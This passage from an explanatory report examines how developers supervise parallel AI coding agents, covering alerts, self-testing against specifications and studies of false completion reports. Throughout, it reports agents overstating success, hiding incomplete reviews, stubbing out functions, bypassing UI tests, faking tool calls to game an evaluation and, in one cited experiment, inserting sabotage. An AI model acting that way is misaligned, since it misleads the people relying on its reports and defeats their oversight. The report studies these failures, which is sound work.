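The last two rows of the table show small increases that could easily be due to chance. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement, but its results don't suggest a change nearly as large as the one in noticing. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

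Interviews after the experiment suggest why. Switching between windows to see what each agent is doing is tedious, but it keeps the developer familiar with the work. Several participants lost some of that familiarity when the dashboard tracked the agents for them, and one described this as "giving up my internal representation". Participants' ratings of how well they knew what each agent was working on rose by about one point, while ratings of overall progress rose by more than two and a half. The smaller gain fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A developer can therefore see from a blinking card that an agent needs help but know too little about its work to provide that help.

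Several features of the study limit how far it applies to remote agents:

- Nobody had to review code, handle pull requests or merge anything. The researchers checked that finished tickets matched real changes in the code, but they didn't measure how well participants verified the work. Reviewing is where the capacity formula and the company data in the previous section put much of the human effort.
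- Fifteen of the 16 participants called themselves beginners or somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Experienced people may already have habits that do the same job.
- The agents ran on the workstation in front of the participant, who had three screens and 20 minutes. A blinking card helps someone who is looking at it. A developer who starts ten remote sessions and goes to a meeting needs the signal to arrive on a phone, or has to accept that a question will wait.
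- The researchers tested their own tool as a package, and participants watched a five-minute video about PILOT before using it. The study therefore can't separate the effects of the planner, the logger, the dashboard and the training.

### Too few alerts and too many

A missed question can waste most of a run. If an agent stops to ask a question after five minutes and the developer comes back after 40, the agent has been idle for 35 minutes and the developer finds a question instead of a pull request. Before they tried ParallelPilot, 11 of the 16 participants said they missed changes in their agents' status, and ten said they were unsure when to step in.

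Alerting on anything suspicious can produce more false alerts than correct ones when real trouble is rare. Suppose a team runs 40 sessions a day and two of them stall. A detector that catches 90% of stalls and wrongly flags 10% of healthy sessions raises, on average, 1.8 correct alerts and 3.8 false ones a day, so about two alerts in three are false. If it flagged only 2% of healthy sessions, 70% of its alerts would be correct. These rates are invented, but false alerts will outnumber correct ones in any system where stalls are rare enough, unless the detector flags very few healthy sessions.

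People who get many false alarms may start to ignore every alarm, which hospital staff know as alarm fatigue. The ParallelPilot study didn't measure this for coding agents, and 20 minutes is probably too short for it to develop. The nearest evidence that Long and colleagues cite is an experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage into their code. Ninety-four percent failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and they reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. People can therefore ignore a correct warning about something serious, but these figures don't show whether earlier false alarms make this worse.

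Even correct alerts pull the developer away from other work. Fourteen of the 16 participants said before the experiment that switching between sessions was mentally taxing. With ParallelPilot, participants' rating of how much switching disrupted their focus fell from 4.50 to 2.69 out of 7, even though they noticed more of the moments when an agent needed them. Clear signals may be less disruptive than constant checking, at least with three agents. With 20 agents each asking one question an hour, the developer would get a question every three minutes.

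Products reduce the number of alerts partly by ranking them. Agent view notifies the developer when a session needs input, finishes or fails, but scheduled sessions trigger a notification only when they need input. It sends notifications only while its screen is open, which helps prevent too many alerts but makes it easier to miss one.

Another approach is to have an agent collect the questions. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running a Mac software company alone with many parallel agents. At first, he marked each session's title green if a pull request was ready, yellow if the agent needed input or red if it was stuck. He dropped the marks because the Claude app already displays each session's state. Now a coordinating agent for each product collects the questions from all of that product's sessions and brings them to him. Another agent oversees the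 coordinators, follows up on stalled work and sends him a digest each morning. This spares him from checking a dozen sessions, but every question now passes through an agent that could misjudge or drop it. Groth reports a huge increase in code commits but gives no count of missed questions.

### When an agent strays and no signal appears

These states describe whether an agent is active, but not whether it is doing the right thing. The agent that exports only the first 25 invoices raises no signal because it hasn't stopped or asked anything. The same is true of an agent that rewrites the whole invoices page while adding the button.

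GitHub's *How to orchestrate agents using mission control* lists five signs that a session is going wrong:

- Tests keep failing, or the agent can't log in to a service or download what it needs.
- Files outside the task appear in the diff, or the agent changes configuration that other parts of the system share.
- The agent starts improving code that nobody asked it to touch.
- The log shows that the agent understood the prompt differently from how the developer meant it.
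- The agent repeats an approach that has already failed.

Software could catch some of these without understanding the task, by counting failed tests, detecting the same command running for the fifth time, or comparing the changed files with a list that the developer supplied. Misunderstandings and unwanted improvements are harder to catch, because whether they count as mistakes depends on what the developer wanted. GitHub recommends reading the session log for these, since it usually shows what the agent intends before it acts. This works well for someone watching one agent but is impractical with fifteen.

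A tidy dashboard may discourage people from checking agents' work closely. One ParallelPilot participant described "a tendency to just keep going forward" and said they were less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. Long and colleagues think the tool drew attention toward keeping agents busy, and they acknowledge that a busy-looking agent may still need inspection.

Developers can detect some kinds of straying by setting limits in advance. If an agent needs permission to access the shared configuration or contact an unfamiliar website, trying to do either produces a prompt or a warning. These limits can't catch the 25-invoice mistake, because exporting the wrong rows requires no special permission. They also add prompts, and a developer who approves 30 harmless requests a day may also approve a harmful one.

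A brief look early in each session takes less time than following the log. GitHub suggests that catching a problem five minutes in might save an hour of ineffective work. In the earlier example, reviewing a finished result took 20 minutes, so spending two minutes on each of ten sessions makes up for the time if it prevents one wasted review. None of these studies measured how often a two-minute look would catch a misread prompt, and it can do so only if the mistake has already appeared in the log.

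## How agents test their own work against a specification

In self-verification, an agent runs tests and demonstrations on its own work before handing it over. This depends on how clearly the specification describes the result. For example, an agent that misreads the prompt and exports only 25 invoices can test its work thoroughly and still deliver the wrong file.

### Turning a request into acceptance criteria

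A criterion is checkable if two people could look at the same result and agree on whether the work meets it. Here is one way to expand the request for a CSV button into five criteria:

| Criterion | Observation that would settle it | Can an automatic test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains every invoice that matches the filters, including those on later pages | Filter 60 invoices down to 40, export, and count the rows | Yes |
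| Each value stays in its own column | Export an invoice for "Lopez, Grant & Co." and read the file back | Yes |
| Users can export only their own company's invoices | Log in at one company and request another company's list | Only for the routes the test tries |
| The file has the columns accountants need | Have an accountant do a month's bookkeeping with it | No |
| Customers can find the button without help | Watch a few customers look for it | No |

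A test can confirm that the file has a due-date column, but not that accountants need one. The developer could make the last two criteria testable by choosing the columns and the button's position in advance, but the test would then check only that the agent followed those choices. For the first criterion, somebody also had to decide that all 40 invoices belong in the file, and no test could make that decision.

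*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, splits each specification into two documents. A requirements document describes the behavior and lists the acceptance criteria. An interface contract gives the exact names, inputs, constants and error messages that other code will rely on. For the CSV button, the contract might specify the file name and the error a user gets when requesting another company's invoices.

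Even these specifications left things out. The lead author examined 60 cases in which the agent's code passed the agent's own tests, which covered every criterion, but failed the benchmark's hidden tests. In 34 cases, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation the code failed to meet. In 12, that expectation followed from the specifications, and in 14 it followed only from the existing code. An agent that never reads the existing code might, for example, write dates differently from every other export in the app.

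More detailed specifications help agents write better tests. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write tests for 30 programs. The tests it wrote from the developers' own documentation caught 4.0% of the faults the researchers had planted, while those it wrote from detailed specifications caught 25.5%. The comparison somewhat favors the detailed specifications, because the researchers derived the faults from them. Across the whole benchmark, the median specification was also more than 5,000 words long, and few developers would write that much for one task.

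### How Devin tests a change

Cognition's Devin enters a test mode when a user asks for a test or accepts its offer to test a new pull request. Pesok writes that early versions often tested unrelated parts of the product, got lost in setup, or missed the behavior that the pull request changed.

Devin now reads the source code and writes a test plan before it starts testing. Pesok found that when models don't have the code, their plans include paths that don't exist in the app. For the CSV button, such a model might plan to open an export menu that doesn't exist. Similarly, a developer writing on techtrenches.dev found that his local agent built buttons from memory and got colors, icons and borders wrong. He then required it to look up each component's design first, and estimates that this eliminated about 80% of the rounds of visual fixes.

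The plan also helps Devin set up the environment. Some features that Cognition tested could be reached only with several services running, particular admin settings and the right feature flags. Working through a login form screenshot by screenshot is slow and expensive for a model, so Devin turned the login into a script that opens an authenticated browser session in seconds. When another setup step takes effort to work out, Devin can propose saving it for later sessions.

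Just before each action, Devin writes down what it expects to happen. Suppose it filters the list to 40 unpaid invoices, writes "the file will have 40 rows", exports the file and gets 25 rows. The written prediction makes it harder for Devin to call the result a pass on the grounds that the screen also shows 25 rows.

Pesok compares this to test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that should pass it, and says Devin misreports its findings less often as a result. Cognition gives no measurements, so we can't tell whether the practice prevents most false passes or only a few. The practice also can't correct a misread prompt. If an agent wrongly thinks the user wants 25 rows, it will write 25 as the expected result and record a pass when it gets 25.

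Devin then clicks, types and scrolls through the app, marking each check as passed, failed or, if it couldn't run the check, untested. For example, if the demo login belongs to only one company, the agent can't try to export a second company's invoices while logged in as the first. Without the "untested" mark, it would have to leave that check out or guess.

If a check fails, the agent can change the code and test again. Pesok doesn't describe this step of test mode in detail, but says that Devin fixes problems found by Cognition's code review tool until the review finds no more. According to Cursor's *Capabilities* documentation, its agents try up to ten times to fix CI failures on their own pull requests. They don't try if the same check already failed on the code they started from, or after a person has added a commit. A limit on attempts prevents an agent from working on a hopeless repair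 indefinitely, but doesn't stop it from weakening the test to get a pass.

At the end, Devin returns a report with labeled screenshots, a video divided into chapters, and a list of the checks that passed or failed. Cognition shortens the pauses between actions in the video so people can watch a long run quickly. This could hide a fault that only shows up as a delay, such as an export that takes 40 seconds.

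### What Cursor's agents hand over

An evidence artifact is a screenshot, video, log or test report attached to a result so that a person can judge it. Cursor's cloud agents attach videos, screenshots and references to logs. In Pesok's account of Devin, the emphasis is on a list of individual checks, while in Cursor's account it is on showing the software in use. A developer who isn't convinced by a Cursor video can take over the agent's remote desktop and try the app there. To check the CSV button, the developer could add 30 invoices to the demo account and export them, without copying the branch to a laptop.

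Teams can also have Cursor put artifacts in a pull request's description on GitHub. Anyone who has an image's long, unguessable web address can then open it without a login, so a screenshot of real customers' invoices shouldn't go there.

Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that replaced a fixed label in Cursor's editor with one that shows the linter's results. The new label should read "No linter errors" for a clean file and "Found N errors" otherwise. The agent tested a clean file and a file with several errors. These were sensible choices, because a label that never changed would fail one of the two tests. But the agent didn't test a file with exactly one error, where the label would read "Found 1 errors" if the agent followed the wording literally.

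Another Cursor agent demonstrated a security flaw by building a web page that stole text from the clipboard and recording the theft on video. One successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but proving that a feature such as export works takes more than one successful run. For the criterion about other companies' invoices, the most useful recording would show the app refusing a request.

### When the test takes an easier route

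Pesok describes two ways browser testing still goes wrong at Cognition. In the first, a model runs JavaScript in the browser to put the app into some state instead of clicking through the interface. For the CSV button, the agent might call the export function directly and get a correct file even though the button does nothing. Pesok calls this cheating, although he notes that it can help test functionality.

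The second problem is timing. A toast is a small message that appears briefly, such as "Export complete". If the agent takes its screenshot too early or too late, the toast isn't in the picture, and the model can misjudge whether it appeared. The agent might then record a false failure and repair code that already works. A script could wait for the message and detect it reliably, but it might also detect a message hidden behind another window.

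An agent can check both an app's interface and the data it stores. The techtrenches.dev developer has his agent operate a chat app in a browser, testing the empty page and a phone-sized screen as well as ordinary messages. The agent then queries the database to confirm that the messages were saved.

### When the code and its tests share a mistake

The same developer gives an example of a misreading that extended from the code to its review. The agent had hidden the chat app's copy button from people who weren't logged in, reasoning that they had read-only access. Two other instances of the same model reviewed the code and defended the choice. The developer saw that copying text is only reading, and had the agent show the button. If the agent had written a test from its original interpretation, the test would have required the button to stay hidden, and the code would have passed.

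Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests a model generated after faulty code often repeated the code's errors. Their fault detection rate was 14%, significantly lower than that of tests generated independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84% of the tests that models generated from buggy code required the buggy behavior, 2.98% exposed it, and the rest did neither. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) explains that a model can mistake faulty behavior for intended behavior and write a test that requires it.

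*FeatureArc* comes closer than these experiments to showing how much an agent's own tests reveal about a whole feature. Wang and colleagues gave ten agents 73 features to build in two to ten stages each, 263 stages in total. Each agent received one specification at a time and kept working on its own code in the same session. It could write and run any tests, but never saw the results of the hidden tests used to decide whether a stage's new behavior worked.

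| Stages | Passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| The agent's last test passed | 52.7% |
| The agent's last test failed | 45.2% |
| The agent's tests covered every acceptance criterion | 54.9% |
| The agent's tests covered only some criteria | 42.1% |
| The agent's last test passed, but the previous stage had failed | 24.5% |

A pass on the agent's last test is therefore weak evidence that the stage works. Covering every criterion is a somewhat better sign, but 45% of the stages where the agent did this still failed. In 239 failed stages, the agent had started from sound code, covered every criterion and seen its last test pass. Just over half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification, and about a quarter from a missed case or unfinished work.

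The hidden tests were strict. In 18.1% of the stages that failed them, the tests didn't compile, often because the agent had used different names or data types from those the tests required. A user might never notice a misnamed function, but code that calls it by the correct name would break.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing. It had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of the dismissals must have been correct, since nearly half of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests. Whenever an agent blames a failure on older code, a developer can ask it to run the test on the starting code.

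Agents also missed earlier mistakes in about 95% of the stages that followed a failure. In the 50 stages where an agent did notice, it repaired the error 34 times. This suggests that a developer who checks each stage before assigning the next could prevent many later failures.

### Tests that check too little

Separating the tests from the code removes one source of shared error, but agents still write weak tests. Egashira and colleagues measured this by making an average of 74 broken copies of each of 165 command-line programs, with every copy violating one requirement. Agents wrote tests from the specification without seeing the program, so faulty code couldn't mislead them. A good set of tests would pass on the original and fail on each broken copy.

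Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, catching 55.5% of the faults. Of its tests, 96.1% were valid, meaning they passed on the correct program. The programs it built from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests on average. It could therefore implement most of the requirements, but its tests often lacked inputs that would reveal a violation.

One specification required a search command to accept several files. A broken copy of the program ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with one file and missed the fault, while Opus used two and caught it. Giving Sol the working program to experiment with raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Having it reason for longer helped more, raising its score from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at the highest, at about five times the cost.

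These percentages may be too pessimistic for ordinary bugs. Most of the planted faults made only one reference test fail, whereas a typical mistake may break several things at once. But agents' tests can also miss a fault that breaks a whole function. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark, replaced an email-processing function with the line "return 0". GPT-5.4's tests still passed, because they used a mailbox whose messages the program had already seen, so zero was the right answer. The reference tests used unread messages and checked that the program marked them as read. A CSV test that exports an empty list would have the same weakness as GPT-5.4's.

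The number of test files an agent writes is also a poor sign of quality. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 agent runs on 500 reported software issues. The test files contained more statements that printed a value than statements that checked one against a condition. For solved issues where it wrote test files, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and five checks per issue. Printing a value can help the agent understand the code, but somebody still has to notice if the value is wrong.

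Chen and colleagues then asked two models to write more test files and two others to write none. The number of solved issues changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Agents told not to write new test files could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show that testing is useless. A modest loss from not writing new test files also remains possible. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues without them, and the uncertainty range for that change extended to a drop of 6.4 percentage points.

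### Problems that the specification leaves out

An agent can also meet every stated criterion and break something that nobody mentioned. A contributor to Pytest, a testing tool for Python, changed how it recognizes folders of installed packages. The change passed review and was merged. Twenty-three days later, users of conda, a popular package manager, found that Pytest was picking up test files from installed packages, because conda didn't create the marker file that the new code looked for.

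Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 cases in which a change did what it should but introduced a defect that a later change fixed. They gave 11 models the original tasks without mentioning the defects, then ran the tests from both changes. On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without introducing the defect. Opus 5 did best, with 24.5%. When the researchers told the agents about the defect, the average success rate rose to 91.2%.

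The benchmark results show how much one more acceptance criterion can help. An agent that would not otherwise test another company's invoices may handle them correctly if the developer thinks to add a sentence about them. The results don't show that agents are worse than people at anticipating problems, because every case in the benchmark is one that a human contributor and any reviewers had missed, typically for about three months.

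General reminders helped less. Prompting Opus 5 to proactively look for problems raised its score by 11 percentage points, but such prompts often made agents worse at the original task. Popular sets of code review instructions didn't improve the scores.

### A port with its tests written in advance

Agents can check their own work much more reliably when a large set of tests existed before they started. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a project. Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, and its 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig had recurring memory errors. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 50 agent workflows to translate the code into Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 agents ran at once on a cloud machine. Sumner monitored them closely, unlike a developer who returns only when a session is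 done. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against either the Zig original or the Rust version. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Willison describes it as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any correct version of a program should pass. Nobody had to write a specification for each function, and the new code couldn't influence tests that already existed. The agents could also compare each Rust file with the Zig original.

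The failing tests became the agents' task list. At the first CI run, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number had fallen to 23. Sumner reports that the final version passed on every platform without the agents skipping or deleting any tests.

A developer adding a CSV button has no such suite for the new file.

Sumner still had to make many decisions that test results couldn't settle. He chose to replace all the code at once and to keep the Rust version close to the original, so that his team could maintain it. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448.

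When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. The code compiled, but the program was useless. He edited the workflow's instructions so that reviewing agents would reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behavior stopped within hours.

One test failed because the program had improved. The test required Bun to report an error when reading text nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory and read the text successfully. When this happens, someone has to decide whether the old test still describes what users need.

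Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried commands by hand and read a lot of the Rust code next to the Zig original. He then merged the new version but held back its official release because he wasn't yet confident enough in it.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. In one, the translation put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from release builds, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke for some users. In another, a command for updating packages printed a stray "r" after their names.

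## How often agents' completion reports are wrong

Sumner could check the Bun port against 60,000 tests that the agents hadn't written. A developer who returns to fifteen finished sessions usually has less evidence and starts with each agent's work report. A claim in a report is unfaithful if the session's records contradict it or don't support it, whether the agent lied or made an honest mistake. The term applies to the report rather than the quality of the work, so an agent whose code works still makes an unfaithful claim if it reports running a test it never ran.

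### More than a third of sampled reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports with the records of the sessions that produced them. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public repositories. The developers had installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the logs, which include the agent's commands and their output.

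The researchers picked 500 sessions at random and took at most one report from each. They excluded sessions without a report and reports that weren't clearly about the agent's own work, which left 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with what had happened before the agent wrote it, and a second verified the judgments.

A claim counted as faithful only if evidence supported every part of it, under the right conditions and for the right version of the code. It counted as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it included a specific assertion that went beyond the records. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful, and claims that the records couldn't settle stayed unresolved. For the CSV button, "All tests pass" would be unfaithful if the log showed that the agent ran only the tests for the invoices page. "The export respects the active filters"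 would be unfaithful if the code ignored the date filter.

By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

Yang and colleagues also give an automatic detector's accuracy on 2,356 individual claims, and those figures imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each. If every report had six claims and the errors fell at random, about three quarters of reports would contain an error. That is twice the actual share, so the errors cluster in some reports. This may be partly because longer reports contain more claims, but a developer who finds one false claim in a report still has good reason to check the others.

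Even a wrong file count is an unfaithful claim, so the 37% isn't the share of tasks that failed. The figure could also be too low, because some claims stayed unresolved. Yang and colleagues describe it as a result for their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical. The sessions also came from developers talking to command-line agents, so the figure may not apply to remote agents.

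### What the false claims are about

To classify unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues used a different sample. They started with exchanges in which a user objected to a claim and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. A model may concede to an objection that is itself mistaken, so the researchers also checked each claim against the records. They left out 56 claims that the records couldn't settle and sorted the other 339 into four categories:

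| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported that all changes for a new dropdown were in place, but other controls on the same page still used text boxes. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent app without ruling out the others. |
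| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the agent wrote the fix. |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

These percentages describe only false claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so they can't be applied to the 162 reports in the other sample. A user will object at once if a button does nothing, but may never question a wrong explanation of why an earlier version failed. Overstated success could therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than it does here.

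In 110 claims in the largest category, the agent overstated how complete the work was, as in the dropdown example. In another 71, the agent promised behavior under a condition that the code didn't handle. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page's own searches still requested 100. In the remaining 56, the agent had completed a real step or check and treated it as proof that the whole feature worked.

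### Two false reports with real evidence behind them

In one case, an agent was working on a pull request from a contributor's fork (a personal copy of the repository). It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in the fork, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request hadn't changed.

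The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried pushing to the branch name it expected, which had no effect on the pull request. It then found that it was using the wrong repository, so it connected to the fork, pushed the merge there, and confirmed that the pull request could merge cleanly.

Running the 225 tests again would not have revealed this mistake, because they checked the code and not how the agent delivered it. Opening the pull request would have revealed it in seconds. A remote agent that opens its own pull request has fewer chances to make this mistake, but could still make it when asked to update a colleague's pull request.

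In the other case, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". There was a healthy result, but it listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started.

The service would presumably have looked just as healthy if the agent had never written the fix. It is useful to ask whether any evidence in a report would look different if the work hadn't been done. Here the developer could answer that by comparing the commit in the health result with the commit that contained the fix.

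### What it costs to put a false report right

Yang and colleagues traced what happened in 286 cases after the agent delivered the false report:

| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Recorded agent time (minutes) | 12.7 | 5.6 | 32.3 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35 | 19 | 86 |

A few long cases pull the means well above the medians, so the medians of three messages and under six minutes better describe a typical correction. Some of the correction work would have been needed anyway, such as pushing to the fork in the pull request case, which was part of the original job.

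For remote agents, however, the recorded time excludes the gaps while an agent waits for the user, and these gaps may be the largest delay. If a developer takes ten minutes to return to the session for each of three messages, a correction that needs less than six minutes of agent time takes over half an hour.

Users were also unhappier in these exchanges. A model labeled 40% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. But the two groups were doing different work, and some users were probably annoyed that the software was still broken, regardless of what the agent had claimed.

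All of this lost time comes from false claims that somebody caught. When a developer believes a false claim, nobody can trace the follow-up work back to it, and a bug that reaches customers this way could take up far more than 13 minutes.

### Why other studies give different rates

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. The researchers used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it did, and human experts checked samples of the results. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of these episodes. The study included sessions from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their admitted cases from SWE-chat's annotations, so the two studies are not independent.

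The 22.58% is a share of complaints, about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions had one, and fewer if some sessions had several. Yang and colleagues checked reports without relying on complaints and found unfaithful claims in 37% of them. Developers may therefore let many false claims pass, although the samples differ too much to estimate how many.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the overall rate of episodes per user message fell during the same period, so the growing share doesn't show that false reports became more common. Command-line sessions also became more common in the later months, and inaccurate reports made up 27% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20% in editors. The increase wasn't statistically significant within either group alone. The safest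 reading is that other problems, such as faulty code, declined faster.

A third study had agents work without a developer to correct them. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, then compared the builders' final reports with their own records:

| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted completion | 40 | 9 |
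| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

Four of the nine claimed that code worked or had passed a check when that code, or the relevant part of it, had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. An agent can easily make such a false claim by editing a file after last testing it.

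*AgentSWE* counted a report as wrong only if it was directly contradicted, a stricter criterion than Yang and colleagues used, so a report could pass even if the work was poor. On the tasks that started from nothing, builders claimed to have finished in 23 of the 42 reports, but the 50 delivered agents averaged 11 points out of 100 on cases the builders hadn't seen. Many builders had evidently done what they described and still hadn't met the requirement.

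Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined simulated customer service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, where a database shows whether the agent did the job. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with the agent claiming success. A developer who reads "done" needs a different figure, the share of success claims that are false. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, that share was about 7%.

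The rate also varied widely by setting. It was 45% of failures for airline tasks and about 47% for retail, but 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checking discourages false claims, but only one domain allowed it, so the difference could have other causes.

In a second benchmark, older models such as GPT-4o handled tasks in personal apps and recorded their own success or failure in a database. When a run failed and the agent recorded a result, it recorded success 75.8% of the time. Advani excluded two other agent designs because they recorded success every time they finished, regardless of the outcome. A "done" status that a program sets by default likewise doesn't show whether the task succeeded.

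The highest rate of misleading reports among current models comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review collections of code or documents, mostly in the vendors' own command-line tools, and logged which files each agent opened, counting a file if the agent saw one distinctive line of it. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 622 of those 774 runs (80.4%), the agent either falsely claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap.

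Smyth and colleagues made these reviews demanding, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. An 80% rate therefore shouldn't be expected for a small job like the CSV button. The rate is more relevant to a request like "check every page of the app for this bug", where an agent can easily skip part of the work and the omission is hard to see in the result.

Here are the main figures with what each one is a share of:

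| Study | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developer complaints that involved a false report | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues, *AgentSWE* | Reports of completion that the records contradict | 23% |
| Advani | Failed customer service runs that ended in a success claim | 36% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80% |

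Only the first and third start from reports that a developer might receive, before anyone knows whether the work failed. They come closest to estimating the chance that a given report is wrong, but neither covers ordinary feature work by remote agents.

AI companies have started to track the problem too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 5 system cards (documents describing a new model's test results and risks) include scores for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic.

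### Why agents make false claims

An agent can draw a mistaken conclusion from real evidence. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study tested a plugin with a simulated client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start without hanging in the real program. It hung when the user tried it. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line showing that 236 files had been checked, then reported "All clean." That line can appear even when the checker finds errors. Both cases fit the 56 claims that treated an intermediate result as proof, but the records can't show whether the agent had doubts it left out.

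Agents can also lose track of what they did or which version they did it to. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.5 described improvements from the fourth round of its work, but the benchmark had selected the third round, which didn't contain them. The "deployed and healthy" report similarly mixed up two versions. Running out of memory is a less likely explanation for the false reviews that Smyth and colleagues found, because they confirmed that all the files together would fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A report may also be wrong because the agent repeats what a subagent (a helper agent that it starts) told it. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model can do this without verifying the claims.

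Training may encourage both kinds of mistake. Developers train models partly by rewarding attempts that a grader judges successful. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing claim that the work is finished, the model gets the same reward for either, and making the claim takes less effort. The model might also score worse for disclosing a gap than for hiding it.

The most direct evidence that training contributes to false reports comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed its earlier o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which the company says reduced the problem. GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Either the remedy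 didn't carry over to long reviews, or something else also contributes.

A related example comes from Qwen-AgentWorld, a system that Yang and colleagues cite. A model that simulated the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. The example shows that training can produce false signs of success, but not how often training explains a coding agent's report. Tang and colleagues and Smyth and colleagues both consider the training explanation plausible, but neither group tested it.

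A false claim is deliberate deception only if the agent represents the claim as false and makes it in order to mislead someone. Smyth and colleagues come closest to showing the first condition, because the record of which files the agent opened was already in its context when it claimed to have read them all. But the agent may not have considered that record, just as a person can sign off a checklist without thinking about each item, and the researchers draw no conclusion about intent.

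Models' written reasoning also doesn't establish whether they meant to deceive. In Advani's study, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the most false successes. It wrote long explanations of why its action should have worked, without checking whether it had. This looks more like rationalization than a plan to deceive, although written reasoning may leave out what actually led to the answer.

Agents have tampered with evidence in at least one case. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls, by agents that expected a scorer to inspect them. This is very different from a routine report that "all tests pass", and it doesn't show that ordinary false reports are deliberate. But it does mean a log can be unreliable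 if the agent can write to it.

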